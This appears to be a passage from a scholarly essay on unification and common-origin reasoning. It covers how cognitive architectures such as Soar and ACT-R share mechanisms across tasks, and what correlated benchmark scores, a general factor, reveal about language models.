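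Blanchard attributes the advantage of lupus to its higher prior. Suppose that each of the three diseases affects 1 person in 1,000 and that flu and Bloom's syndrome are independent. Then 1 person in 1,000 has lupus, but only 1 in a million has both flu and Bloom's syndrome. Like Myrvold's formula for support, Blanchard's formula for the logarithm of a hypothesis's prior is a sum. It adds the log priors of the explanations that the hypothesis gives for each finding to the mutual information between those explanations, which Blanchard calls *explanatory coherence*. The base-2 logarithm of 1/1,000 is about −10. Flu and Bloom's syndrome are independent, so their mutual information is 0 and the sum is −10 − 10 + 0 = −20. Lupus explains both symptoms, so its explanation of one guarantees its explanation of the other, and the sum is −10 − 10 + 10 = −10. The difference of 10 bits corresponds to the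 factor of 1,000 between the two priors.

The advantage disappears if the single cause is rare enough. If 1 person in 10 had flu and 1 in 1,000 had Bloom's syndrome, 1 in 10,000 would have both, and a single disease rarer than that would be the less probable diagnosis. Myrvold therefore rejects any general rule that favours common origins when we set priors. The only maxim he will defend is "place little prior credence in things you take to be improbable", which he admits is empty.

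A single training process produces all of a language model's mechanisms, so separate mechanisms are not much like independent diseases. If training has a 0.9 probability of producing a working mechanism for each task that comes up often enough, the prior for four separate mechanisms is about 0.66. Training might be less likely to produce one mechanism flexible enough to serve all four tasks. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a common mechanism deserves the higher prior, because that depends on how networks learn.

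Blanchard's account also supports less than Lange wanted. It favours a common origin over two separate causes, but its coherence term does not favour a common origin over a brute coincidence. Blanchard accepts this but points out that such coincidences usually have very low prior probabilities.

### When the lights go out across a city

In 2002, the historian of science Michel Janssen argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein all relied on *common-origin inferences*, which "trace striking coincidences back to common origins" and count the resulting explanation as evidence (Norton, 2025, *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction*). People reason this way every day. When all the lights in a city go out at once, we conclude that the power has failed, not that everyone happened to turn off their lights at the same time.

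Norton thinks that such inferences succeed only when facts about the particular subject support them. When a city's lights all go out, we can infer a power failure because we know that they depend on one power supply. The inference would fail if we also knew that the residents had planned to switch off their lights in protest. Newton gave the light of a cooking fire and of the sun as an example of like effects with like causes, but one comes from combustion and the other from nuclear fusion. Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by supposing that they all contain a substance called phlogiston. They assumed that compounds inherit the properties of their ingredients. Table salt is a counterexample, since it is made of a metal that explodes in water and a poisonous gas.

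Someone who infers that a model has a general intelligence because it does well in many subjects makes a similar assumption, that performances with something in common must share an ingredient. Norton's remedy for a weak inference is to collect more facts about the topic, which here means facts about what happens inside the model during each task.

Duerr and Wolf (2025), in *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints*, draw a more limited conclusion from Janssen's examples. They argue that a hypothesis is worth pursuing if it accounts for many things at once, but that believing it requires further evidence. Copernicus's system was promising long before it was well confirmed. Norton reports that Janssen, too, now regards common-origin inferences more as incentives for research. On this view, high scores on many tests can justify looking for a common mechanism without justifying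 the belief that there is one.

### How surprising a shared mechanism is

*Unification and Surprise* (Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, 2025) argues that Myrvold considers too narrow a range of evidence. In their view, the discovery that a unified theory fits the data is itself evidence, provided there was good reason to doubt that any such theory existed. They credit the idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who was impressed that Newton's inverse-square law explained all three of Kepler's laws when nobody had seen a connection between them.

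Let *u* be the prior probability that the right theory of some subject is a unified one. Let *s* be the probability that some unified theory would fit the available data even if the right theory were not unified. After someone finds a unified theory that fits, the probability that the right theory is unified becomes

*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *s*)

If scientists were certain to find a unified theory whatever the truth, *s* is 1 and the probability stays at *u*. Castellani and colleagues give an example in which *u* is 2/11, or about 0.18. If *s* is 0.1, the discovery raises the probability to 0.69. They reduce this to 0.66 for the particular theory that scientists found, because a second unified theory might fit as well.

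They use the formula to explain why conspiracy theories deserve so little credit for tying many events together. An ingenious person can build a conspiracy theory around almost any set of events, so *s* is close to 1. They make a milder criticism of two theories about how the Indo-European languages spread, one based on the expansion of farming and the other on horse riding. The data were loose enough that a careful scholar could expect to find some unified account, and recent genetic evidence has made both theories more doubtful.

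The formula is an application of Bayes' rule, so Myrvold need not dispute the arithmetic. It adds a reason to ask how the researchers arrived at their hypothesis. For a language model, *u* can be the prior probability that several tasks depend on one mechanism that does the same job in each. Then *s* is the probability that researchers would report a shared mechanism if the tasks did not depend on one.

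In a network trained as one system, *s* can easily be high. Every task passes through the same layers, and some components may be necessary for all of them, as a power supply is for every program on a computer. Some overlap will also occur by chance. If a network has 1,000 components and each of two tasks relies on 100 of them picked at random, the tasks will have 10 in common on average. Researchers who can choose which components to examine and how much overlap counts will often find something to report. If *u* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.9, their report raises the probability of a shared mechanism only to 0.32.

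A more specific finding would be less likely without a shared mechanism. Suppose researchers work out what a component does in English arithmetic problems and correctly predict how altering it will change the answers to problems in Japanese. If the chance of such a success without a shared mechanism is 0.05, the same prior of 0.3 rises to 0.90. Instead of guessing *s*, researchers can estimate it by applying their method to tasks they have good reason to think are unrelated, or to a network with random weights, and counting how often it yields a "shared mechanism".

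Training a network as one system may also raise *u*. The same weights have to serve every task, so a routine learned for one task is available for others. If this makes sharing likely from the start, finding it will not change the probability much, because the probability was already high. An unsurprising result is also weak evidence when we had reason to expect only some overlap in parts, but in that case we had no independent grounds to expect a mechanism that does the same job across tasks.

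## What cognitive architectures achieved with a few fixed mechanisms

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to produce all of a mind's behaviour once someone adds knowledge. Researchers have been building such systems since the late 1950s, some to model people and some as a route to general AI. They know that tasks in these systems share mechanisms because they designed them that way, whereas in a trained network they have to find out. The record of cognitive architectures therefore shows how much generality a few shared mechanisms bring.

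### One method for many problems

In August 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved a theorem from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had built it with methods that worked only for propositional logic. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the three began work in 1957 on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept its method for solving problems separate from its description of any particular task.

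GPS used *means-ends analysis*. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate it with someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. GPS compares the current state with the goal and finds the most important difference, a distance of more than 2,000 miles. It then selects the operator, or action, that best reduces this difference, in this case taking a commercial flight. The traveller cannot board yet, because they have no ticket and are not at the airport. GPS treats each missing condition as a new problem and applies the same method to it.

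GPS solved a variety of problems this way, but a programmer had to choose how to describe each problem, including which facts GPS would keep track of and which operators it could use. That choice could matter more than the method. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A solver that can only try out digits has 362,880 ways to fill in the other nine letters. One that also keeps track of carries can work out that D + D is 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column. R is then the last digit of L + L + 1, so it must be odd. These two steps rule out 94 percent of the candidates, leaving 20,160, and the solver can take them because a programmer included carries in the description.

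### Newell's case for unified theories

In his 1973 paper "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win", Newell argued that psychologists were running experiments to settle narrow questions, such as whether people search their memory for one thing at a time or for several at once, and that the answers were not adding up to an account of the mind. He thought psychologists already had enough data to work out much of the mind's structure, provided that they required a single theory to fit all the data.

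The full case came in a 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) said that the field had a massive number of reliable regularities and many small theories that each explained a few of them, and that it now had the tools to attempt theories that covered everything from pressing a button to learning to reason.

A single theory of many tasks has less freedom than a separate theory for each. If a theorist sets the length of a basic mental step at 50 milliseconds to explain how fast people press a button, the same figure also has to fit reading and arithmetic. Measurements from one task then help predict results in another, which Myrvold calls mutual-information unification. Newell compared the competition between such theories to a high jump, in which a newcomer has to clear the existing height just to qualify. He offered an architecture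 called Soar as one competitor and wanted others.

### How Soar works

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building Soar in the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes it as a set of fixed building blocks for AI agents whose abilities approach those of people. Soar treats every task as a search through a *problem space*, made up of the possible states of a situation and the operators that turn one state into another. In the DONALD puzzle, a state is a partial assignment of digits, and an operator assigns one more digit.

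Working memory holds the current state and the goal. Long-term memory holds rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Soar repeats one *decision cycle*, in which it takes in new input, fires the rules that propose and compare operators, selects one operator, applies it, and sends out any resulting commands.

According to the official Soar manual, Soar reaches an *impasse* when no rule proposes an operator, when several operators are available and nothing decides between them, or when it has selected an operator but its rules do not specify how to apply it. Soar then creates a substate, in which the goal is to resolve the impasse, and runs the same decision cycle there. If the substate reaches an impasse of its own, Soar creates another substate below it.

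When a substate produces a result, Soar stores a new rule that summarises how it reached that result, a process called *chunking*. The next time the same conditions hold, the rule supplies the result at once and no impasse occurs. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes chunking as continuous, so that an agent learns as part of whatever else it is doing.

The manual's running example is a table with three blocks, A, B and C. Suppose the goal is to stack A on B and B on C. The steps below are simplified.

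1. Soar's rules propose six moves, since each block could go on either of the other two.
2. No rule prefers one move to another, so Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate.
3. In the substate, Soar tries out each move on a copy of the situation. If B goes onto C first, one more move finishes the tower. If A goes onto B first, Soar has to take it off again before it can move B, and the tower takes four moves. All five of the alternatives to moving B onto C need at least three.
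4. The substate returns a preference for moving B onto C, which resolves the impasse.
5. Soar looks back at which facts it used. The goal mattered, and so did the fact that nothing was on top of any of the blocks. Their names and colours did not.
6. It stores the rule "If the goal is *x* on *y* and *y* on *z*, and all three are clear, prefer moving *y* onto *z*."

The rule works for any three clear blocks, including ones Soar has never encountered. It also helps a little with taller towers. If the goal is A on B on C on D, the rule matches twice and narrows the twelve possible moves to two, moving B onto C and moving C onto D. Only the second is right, so Soar reaches another impasse and has to search again. The rule doesn't help with tasks that involve no stacking.

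### What Soar explained

Chunking grew out of research on practice. Around 1980 Newell and Rosenbloom found that, on a wide range of tasks, the time people take falls with practice according to a power law, *T* = *aN*^−*b*, where *N* is the number of times someone has done the task and *a* and *b* depend on the task. If *a* is 10 seconds and *b* is 0.5, the first attempt takes 10 seconds, the hundredth takes 1 second and the ten-thousandth takes a tenth of a second. Chunking can explain why improvement slows down. Small patterns recur constantly, so a learner soon has rules for them. Larger patterns save more time but come up less often, so their rules take longer to learn.

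Newell and Rosenbloom chose chunking because it could explain this curve, so the curve is a weak test of it. Chunking's usefulness for other purposes is better evidence. R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers, relied on a large number of specific rules. Laird and Rosenbloom report that when they and Newell rebuilt part of R1 in Soar, they could give the program general but slow knowledge of the task, and chunking turned this into fast, specific rules. In his book, Newell also applied Soar to typing, memory, logic puzzles, understanding sentences, following instructions and how children come to understand a balance beam.

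Learned rules could also make Soar slower. Before each decision, Soar has to check which rules match its working memory, and some rules take a long time to check. For example, a rule about a route through a city might require a chain of six steps, each to a neighbouring junction. If every junction has four neighbours, there can be 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations to check, even when the rule turns out not to apply. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom studied such rules in 1990 and proposed limiting what a rule could express. However, a message-handling program called Dispatcher-Soar learned more than 10,000 rules, and Laird and Rosenbloom report that matching did not slow down in some applications. A mechanism that every task shares can spread problems as well as benefits, and Soar's designers had to build and run the system to find out which would be greater.

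### Doubts about Soar

The philosopher Patrick Suppes enjoyed Newell's book but doubted that problem spaces explained much. His 1992 paper *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* compared them to a "particle-space hypothesis" that physicists should formulate every problem in terms of particles. Physics would make no progress until somebody added specific assumptions about how particles behave. In Kitcher's terms, the pattern lacks stringency, because almost any task can be described as a search through states if we are free to choose the states, as the DONALD puzzle shows.

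Suppes also thought that Newell had said too little about language, on which psychologists had published more than 10,000 articles. Animals without language also have most of the features that Newell listed as signs that Soar resembled human thinking, such as pursuing goals and being easy to distract. And Soar had no central place for probability, although people face uncertainty in everything they perceive, plan and do.

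Cooper and Shallice (1995) reached a harsher verdict in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. They concluded that Soar was "ill specified" as a psychological theory and did not stand up to close empirical testing. A program has to specify every detail in order to run, and many of those details are not meant as claims about the mind. If the program behaves as people do, it can be hard to tell whether the theory or an incidental programming choice explains the match. They argued that Newell had no adequate answer to this problem, or to the difficulties that had beset the grand psychological theories of the 1930s. They did not rule out unified theories, but thought such theories needed rigorous tests and much more care about method.

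Newell had already conceded that Soar's treatments of different tasks varied in depth and adequacy, and had presented Soar as an example of what a unified theory would look like. This makes the failures count less against Soar, but it also makes the successes weaker evidence for its particular mechanisms. Newell also defended Soar as a theory that keeps changing, using the ideas of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists work in *research programmes*, protecting a core of assumptions and revising an outer layer, and that a programme deserves support as long as its revisions lead to new predictions that turn out to be right. In 2006 Cooper checked this defence against the histories of Soar and a rival architecture, ACT-R. Both broadly fitted Lakatos's description, but both had also undergone revisions that fell short of his standard, and Soar had more of them.

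### ACT-R and the strength of a memory

The psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour, whereas Soar's builders aimed first to build capable AI agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how much the two have in common. In ACT-R, separate modules handle perception, movement, the current goal and memory for facts. Each module has a *buffer*, a small store that holds one structured item. Rules can read and change only what is in the buffers. ACT-R fires one rule at a time, and each firing takes about 50 milliseconds in a model of a person.

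To add 2 and 3 in ACT-R, for example, one rule detects the problem in the goal buffer and requests a matching fact from memory. Memory returns "2 + 3 = 5" to its own buffer, and a second rule copies the 5 into the goal. With practice, ACT-R can merge the two rules into one that goes straight from the problem to the answer.

How quickly memory returns a fact depends on the fact's *activation*, a number that rises with use and falls with time. Its basic part is

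*A* = ln(*t*₁^−*d* + *t*₂^−*d* + … + *t*ₙ^−*d*)

Each *t* is the time since a particular occasion when the person met or used the fact, and *d* is the decay rate, which modellers usually set at 0.5. Every occasion leaves a trace that fades, and activation is the logarithm of the sum of the traces. If someone saw a telephone number 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago, the traces are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. They add up to 1.83, so the activation is ln(1.83), or about 0.61.

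Sixteen seconds later, if the person has not looked at the number again, the traces have shrunk to 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, and activation is about −0.41. Recall time is proportional to *e*^−*A*. If the constant of proportionality is 1 second, recall takes 0.55 seconds at first and 1.5 seconds after the delay. One equation covers practice and forgetting, and modellers can use it to calculate recall time for any schedule of study. The full theory adds terms for context, partial matches and random noise, which make it more realistic but also give the modeller more to adjust.

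Niels Taatgen and Anderson used these mechanisms to model how children learn the English past tense. Many children say "went", then switch to "goed" for a while, and later return to "went". The model starts by recalling past tenses it has heard or by copying the pattern of another verb. ACT-R's rule learning turns the copying into a general rule, "add -ed", which the model applies too widely. The irregular forms gain activation each time they occur, until the model recalls them instead of applying the rule. It learns this without corrections from adults. The model also explains why irregular verbs tend to be common ones, since an irregular form that people rarely hear never gains enough activation to stay in use.

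### Twelve criteria for a theory of the mind

In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere proposed the Newell test for theories of cognition, with twelve criteria taken from lists by Newell. A theory should explain how the mind behaves flexibly, works in real time, adapts, uses vast knowledge, copes with a changing world, combines different kinds of knowledge, uses language, is aware of itself, learns, develops during childhood, evolved, and runs on a brain.

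Anderson and Lebiere graded ACT-R and *classical connectionism*, their term for the neural-network models of the 1980s and their close descendants. Because ACT-R was their own theory, they did not think they could compare the two fairly, so they graded each theory on each criterion relative to its own performance on the others. Both theories did worst on evolution. ACT-R did best on real time, because it specifies how long each step takes, and worse on language, self-awareness, development and the brain. Connectionism did best on the brain and well on language and development, but worse on real time and on combining knowledge.

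Several commentators thought Anderson and Lebiere had compared ACT-R with a weak rival. Ron Sun and Francisco Calvo Garzón argued that newer neural networks, including hybrids with symbolic components, would have earned better grades. Taatgen criticised the test itself, in which a theory gains credit for covering many things that people do but loses none for also allowing things that people never do. A theory of language, for example, should rule out some imaginable languages. ACT-R does rule out a language in which the common verbs are regular and the rare ones irregular.

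Prasad Tadepalli doubted that architectures were theories, arguing that they resemble programming languages and that a good program is not evidence for the language it is written in. Any system that learns from noisy examples needs more of them to learn an exception than to learn a rule, so the fact that few uncommon verbs are irregular is not particular evidence for ACT-R. This seems right about that one finding, but few rivals would also predict, from the same equation, when the child makes errors and how long it takes to recall a telephone number.

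Every model consists of the architecture plus rules that somebody wrote for the task, and Richard Young offered a way to divide the credit between them. Young and Andrew Howes call the rules *compliant* if they mostly leave the architecture to behave as it tends to and intervene only occasionally to keep it on course. Much of the credit belongs to the architecture when a model with compliant rules predicts behaviour well, but if the rules have to force the architecture into the right behaviour, the credit belongs to whoever wrote them. Anderson and Lebiere accepted this as an improvement on their first criterion, although nobody had yet defined compliance precisely enough to measure it.

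Anderson and Lebiere also replied that they had meant the test to show where each theory needed work, not to pass or fail anyone. They thought accurate prediction should count for half of any final judgment. An earlier version of ACT-R had tried to explain everything from one small set of principles, as Soar did, but they had come to see this as an obstacle. They pointed out that nobody expects the same principles to explain breathing and digestion, and saw no more reason to expect it of hearing and control of the hands. In terms of Miłkowski's distinction, they were giving up some unification for integration.

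### What the architectures have in common

By 2017 several architectures had become similar enough for Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom to describe what the architectures had in common. They called this a standard model of the mind, and it was later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. Working memory is at its centre and connects perception, movement, and separate long-term memories for skills and facts. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) reports that the model includes sixteen assumptions about how the parts work. One is that the mind makes decisions one after another, about 50 milliseconds apart. Another is that planning and other complex behaviour come from long sequences of these decisions rather than from separate modules.

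The second assumption is a strong claim about shared mechanisms. If it is true, a person runs the same short cycle with different contents when planning a holiday, following an argument or reflecting on a mistake. Other architectures, such as Clarion, add special modules for thinking about one's own thinking. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) instead uses the existing cycle for this, with additional information about the agent's own processing in working memory.

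Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model on brain scans of 200 people who each performed seven kinds of task. They matched each component of the model to a brain region and checked whether activity in one region influenced activity in another along the paths the model predicts. They then compared the model's fit with that of six other arrangements of the same regions. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the Common Model "vastly outperforms all other architectures".

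The same arrangement did best across such different tasks, which is good evidence for a common layout. It is weaker evidence for common mechanisms, because signals can travel along the same paths in two tasks while the regions at either end process them differently. The result also depends on which six rivals the researchers chose. The Common Model leaves out anything its supporters disagree on and doesn't have to be runnable as a program, so it cannot by itself predict how long a task will take or what mistakes people will make.

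### Language models inside an architecture

Language models have much of the knowledge that cognitive architectures lack, so researchers have begun to combine the two. *CogRec* (2025) is a recommender system that uses Soar to make decisions. When Soar reaches an impasse because its rules don't cover a case, it sends a description of the problem to a language model. Chunking then turns the model's response into a permanent rule, so Soar can handle similar cases without querying the model again.

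Others use language models to write the rules in advance. *NL2GenSym* (2025) generates Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language, with a puzzle about measuring water with jugs as its example. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines how well language models can translate models built in ACT-R and Soar. Language agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) traces which mechanisms of the older architectures reappear in these agents and which are still missing.

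These hybrids reduce the work of writing rules by hand, but they make it harder to tell where an ability comes from. If CogRec gives a good recommendation in an unfamiliar case, the knowledge probably came from the language model, and Soar's fixed mechanisms mainly determined when to query the model and how to store the result.

The design also means that correcting a common source of biased recommendations does not correct what the system has already learned from it. Suppose the language model gives biased advice and Soar turns it into a rule. If a developer later retrains the model, its advice at future impasses will improve, but the old rule will keep firing. Because that rule prevents the impasse, Soar will not consult the improved model in the cases the rule covers.

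### How much the fixed mechanisms contributed

The architectures constrained predictions most tightly where they specified times and limits. ACT-R cannot press a button less than 100 milliseconds after a light comes on, and it takes longer to both add and multiply two numbers than to do either alone. People have similar limits. Anderson and Lebiere reported that undergraduates in their classes were building models that predicted, in seconds, how long people would take, without adjusting any parameters to fit the data. Unrelated theories, one per task, could not have produced such predictions.

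The constraints were looser in other respects. Laird notes that ACT-R's small buffers are a handicap in practical applications, so modellers often add buffers for a particular task, for example to store intermediate results while processing a sentence. With each addition, a little less of the system is fixed across tasks. Soar does not limit the size of working memory. This makes it easier to build capable agents, but it also makes Soar less likely to reproduce the errors people make when they try to hold too much in mind.

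Neither architecture is much help in predicting which tasks a system will be able to do, because that depends on the rules somebody gives it. Laird and Rosenbloom's list of Newell's systems includes thirteen programs built on Soar by 1992, including programs for solving syllogisms, switching railway wagons, managing a warehouse and browsing a database. Most had their own developers, who supplied knowledge of the task. All thirteen programs ran on the same mechanisms, but no single program on the list could do all thirteen jobs.

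Newell knew that hand-written knowledge was a bottleneck. In the late 1970s, before Soar, he led a project to build a large rule-based system that would acquire all its knowledge from people's instructions. The team built many versions, but none could take general instructions and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure". In 2003, Anderson and Lebiere admitted to a milder form of the same problem in ACT-R. A modeller typically has to specify more in ACT-R than in a neural network before learning can take over, which they attributed to ACT-R's more complex tasks.

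Newell had treated flexible behaviour as *computational universality*, the ability to carry out any computation that a computer could, given enough memory and time. ACT-R has this ability, apart from its memory errors and noise, and so do most rule-based systems. But universality means only that suitable rules exist for every task a computer could do, and it does not help the system find them.

Suppose a system receives five yes-or-no facts and has to give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of facts, and the correct answer to each could be yes or no, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different tasks. A universal system can perform all of them, but if they are equally likely, picking out the right one takes 32 bits of information. Universality supplies none of that information, which has to come from a programmer, from experience, or from a built-in tendency to expect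 some tasks more than others.

Reach depends on the last two. Soar's rule about the three blocks had some reach because it applied to blocks that were new to Soar, but it came from a search that used operators someone had already defined. Neither the decision cycle nor chunking could supply the operators for a new subject. Language models get far more of what they need from training, which is a large part of why one model can do work that once required many separate Soar programs. A mechanism that has gained knowledge through training may therefore support a prediction about untested tasks that it would not support without that knowledge.

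## What correlations between test scores show

Nobody designs a language model's mechanisms the way Newell's team designed Soar's, so researchers often start with behavior, comparing the scores of many models on many tests. Psychologists have studied people this way for more than a century, and they were the first to infer general intelligence from correlated scores.

### Spearman's inference

Pupils who get good marks in English also tend to get good marks in mathematics. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 0 when there is no linear relation, 1 when the scores rise together in an exact linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. When the scores on all tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern the *positive manifold*. Charles Spearman attributed it to a single general ability, now known as *g*, in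 *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904).

The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the theory of general intelligence, and criticizes modern versions of it, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). The theory treats a mark in English as the sum of general ability (g), ability specific to English, and chance. It assumes that the specific abilities are unrelated to one another, so any correlation between marks in English and mathematics must come from g.

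A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If g is the only link between two tests, as in this theory, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and tests with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Among pupils with the same amount of g, the correlations should disappear. With ten tests, ten loadings would have to account for all 45 correlations, which makes the theory stringent in Kitcher's sense.

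The leftover correlations were close to zero in Spearman's own data but not in later, larger and more varied sets of tests, so his original theory was wrong. Psychologists responded by treating g as the largest of several factors, or as the top of a hierarchy with broad abilities below it. Shalizi thinks these changes improved the description of test scores but made factor analysis nearly useless for explaining them.

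### How to compute a first component

Studies of language models often use the first principal component as their measure of a general factor. A researcher computes it in four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1.
3. Give each test a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and add up each model's weighted scores.
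4. Choose the weights that make these sums vary as much as possible from model to model.

The variance of the sums is the first *eigenvalue* of the table of correlations, λ₁. Each test contributes a variance of 1, so *K* tests have a total variance of *K*, and the first component accounts for λ₁/*K* of it. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, the weights are all equal and λ₁ = 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. With four tests, λ₁ is 2.5 (62.5 percent of the variance) if every pair correlates at 0.5, and 1 (25 percent) if the tests are unrelated.

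Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains this distinction and applies the method to language models. In the example with correlations of 0.5, each test has a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, on the general factor, which accounts for 50 percent of the variance. A principal component accounts for a higher percentage given the same correlations, so comparisons between studies have to allow for which method each one used.

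Even if the first component accounts for a high percentage of the variance, one dimension may not be enough. Suppose two verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.9, as do two spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. The first component again accounts for 62.5 percent. But a second component, the contrast between verbal and spatial scores, now accounts for 32.5 percent, whereas no other component in the earlier example accounted for more than 12.5 percent. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer made the general point in Cato Unbound (2007) that tests can all correlate positively and still need any number of dimensions to describe them.

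Large general factors are also easy to produce. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests on a computer, a thousand times. On average, a single factor described 47 percent of the variance, which is within the range that psychologists report for real intelligence tests.

### Thomson's independent elements

Godfrey Thomson, who argued with Spearman for decades, realised by 1914 that the correlations between test scores could be explained without a general ability (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). In his model, the mind contains many small independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

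Suppose there are 100 independent elements, each with a variance of 1, and each test score is the sum of 50 of them chosen at random. Each element in the first test has a one-in-two chance of being in the second, so two tests share about 25. Only the shared elements make the scores vary together, so the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the variance of a test score, or about 25/50 = 0.5. If each test draws on 80 elements, two tests share about 64, and the correlation is about 64/80 = 0.8.

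No element in this model is general. With ten tests of 50 elements each, a given element has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in all ten, so most likely none does. The first component still accounts for 55 percent of the variance. With 80 elements per test, about eleven would appear in all ten tests by chance, but they would make up only a small part of each test, and with thirty tests there would probably be none.

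The model can also reproduce Spearman's strict prediction. Suppose four tests draw on 81, 64, 49 and 36 of the 100 elements. The first two share about 52, and dividing that by √(81 × 64) = 72 gives a correlation of 0.72, which is also the product of Spearman's loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. The other pairs match too, because each loading is the square root of the fraction of elements the test uses. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary conclude in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about how the brain works. Thomson called g "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon" (quoted in Tredoux, *A gaggle of g's*, 2025).

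The difference between the two theories would matter a lot to anyone trying to improve the system. In Spearman's theory, raising g raises every score. In Thomson's model with 50 elements per test, improving one element affects only about half the tests, and it changes just one of the 50 elements that each of those tests uses.

Psychologists have since proposed two other ways to get a positive manifold without a general ability. In the mutualism model of Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities start out independent and help one another grow during childhood, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from a science book. In Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016), each test requires several processes, and some of these, such as those that control attention, are used in many tests, so a weakness in one can lower performance on all of those tests.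 This comes closer to a shared mechanism, but attention would be only one of several processes involved. Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric* g, the statistical pattern, from *psychological* g, a single capacity that causes it, and classes Thomson's model, mutualism and process overlap as theories in which the first exists but the second does not.

### General factors among language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of text, accounted for 82 percent of the variance. The study had hardly more models than tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, although a second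 statistical method gave similar factors. The models were also of the GPT-3 generation, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. Among people, average correlations are usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

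Ilić and Gignac point out that this comparison favours the models. Several of their tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance, and none tested spatial ability. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their first hypothesis, a general factor with four broad abilities below it, did not fit the data. They settled on a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

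They called the result "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that a model has picked up from its training. Krakauer describes them as having decided on achievement, but they left the question open. If the factor reflects how much material the models have learned, it gives little reason to expect success on tasks that the material did not cover.

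More recent models still show a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, or sets of test questions. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Parallel analysis*, a method for choosing how many factors to keep by comparing the eigenvalues with those of random data, supported only one. In another large collection of results, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70 percent of the variance, but up to three components passed the same kind of check.

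A study's benchmarks limit what its general factor can cover. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models tests adapted from neuropsychology, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the picture version measures a separate ability, but the result is a reason not to assume that scores on every new test will correlate with scores on the old ones.

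### Removing the trend over time

Newer language models tend to be better at everything, which could by itself produce a general factor. Krakauer examined this with 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

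Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, the average correlation was 0.71 and the first component accounted for 77 percent of the variance, which matches the formula for equal correlations, (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5 = 0.77. Models that scored above the trend for their release date in one subject usually did so in the others too.

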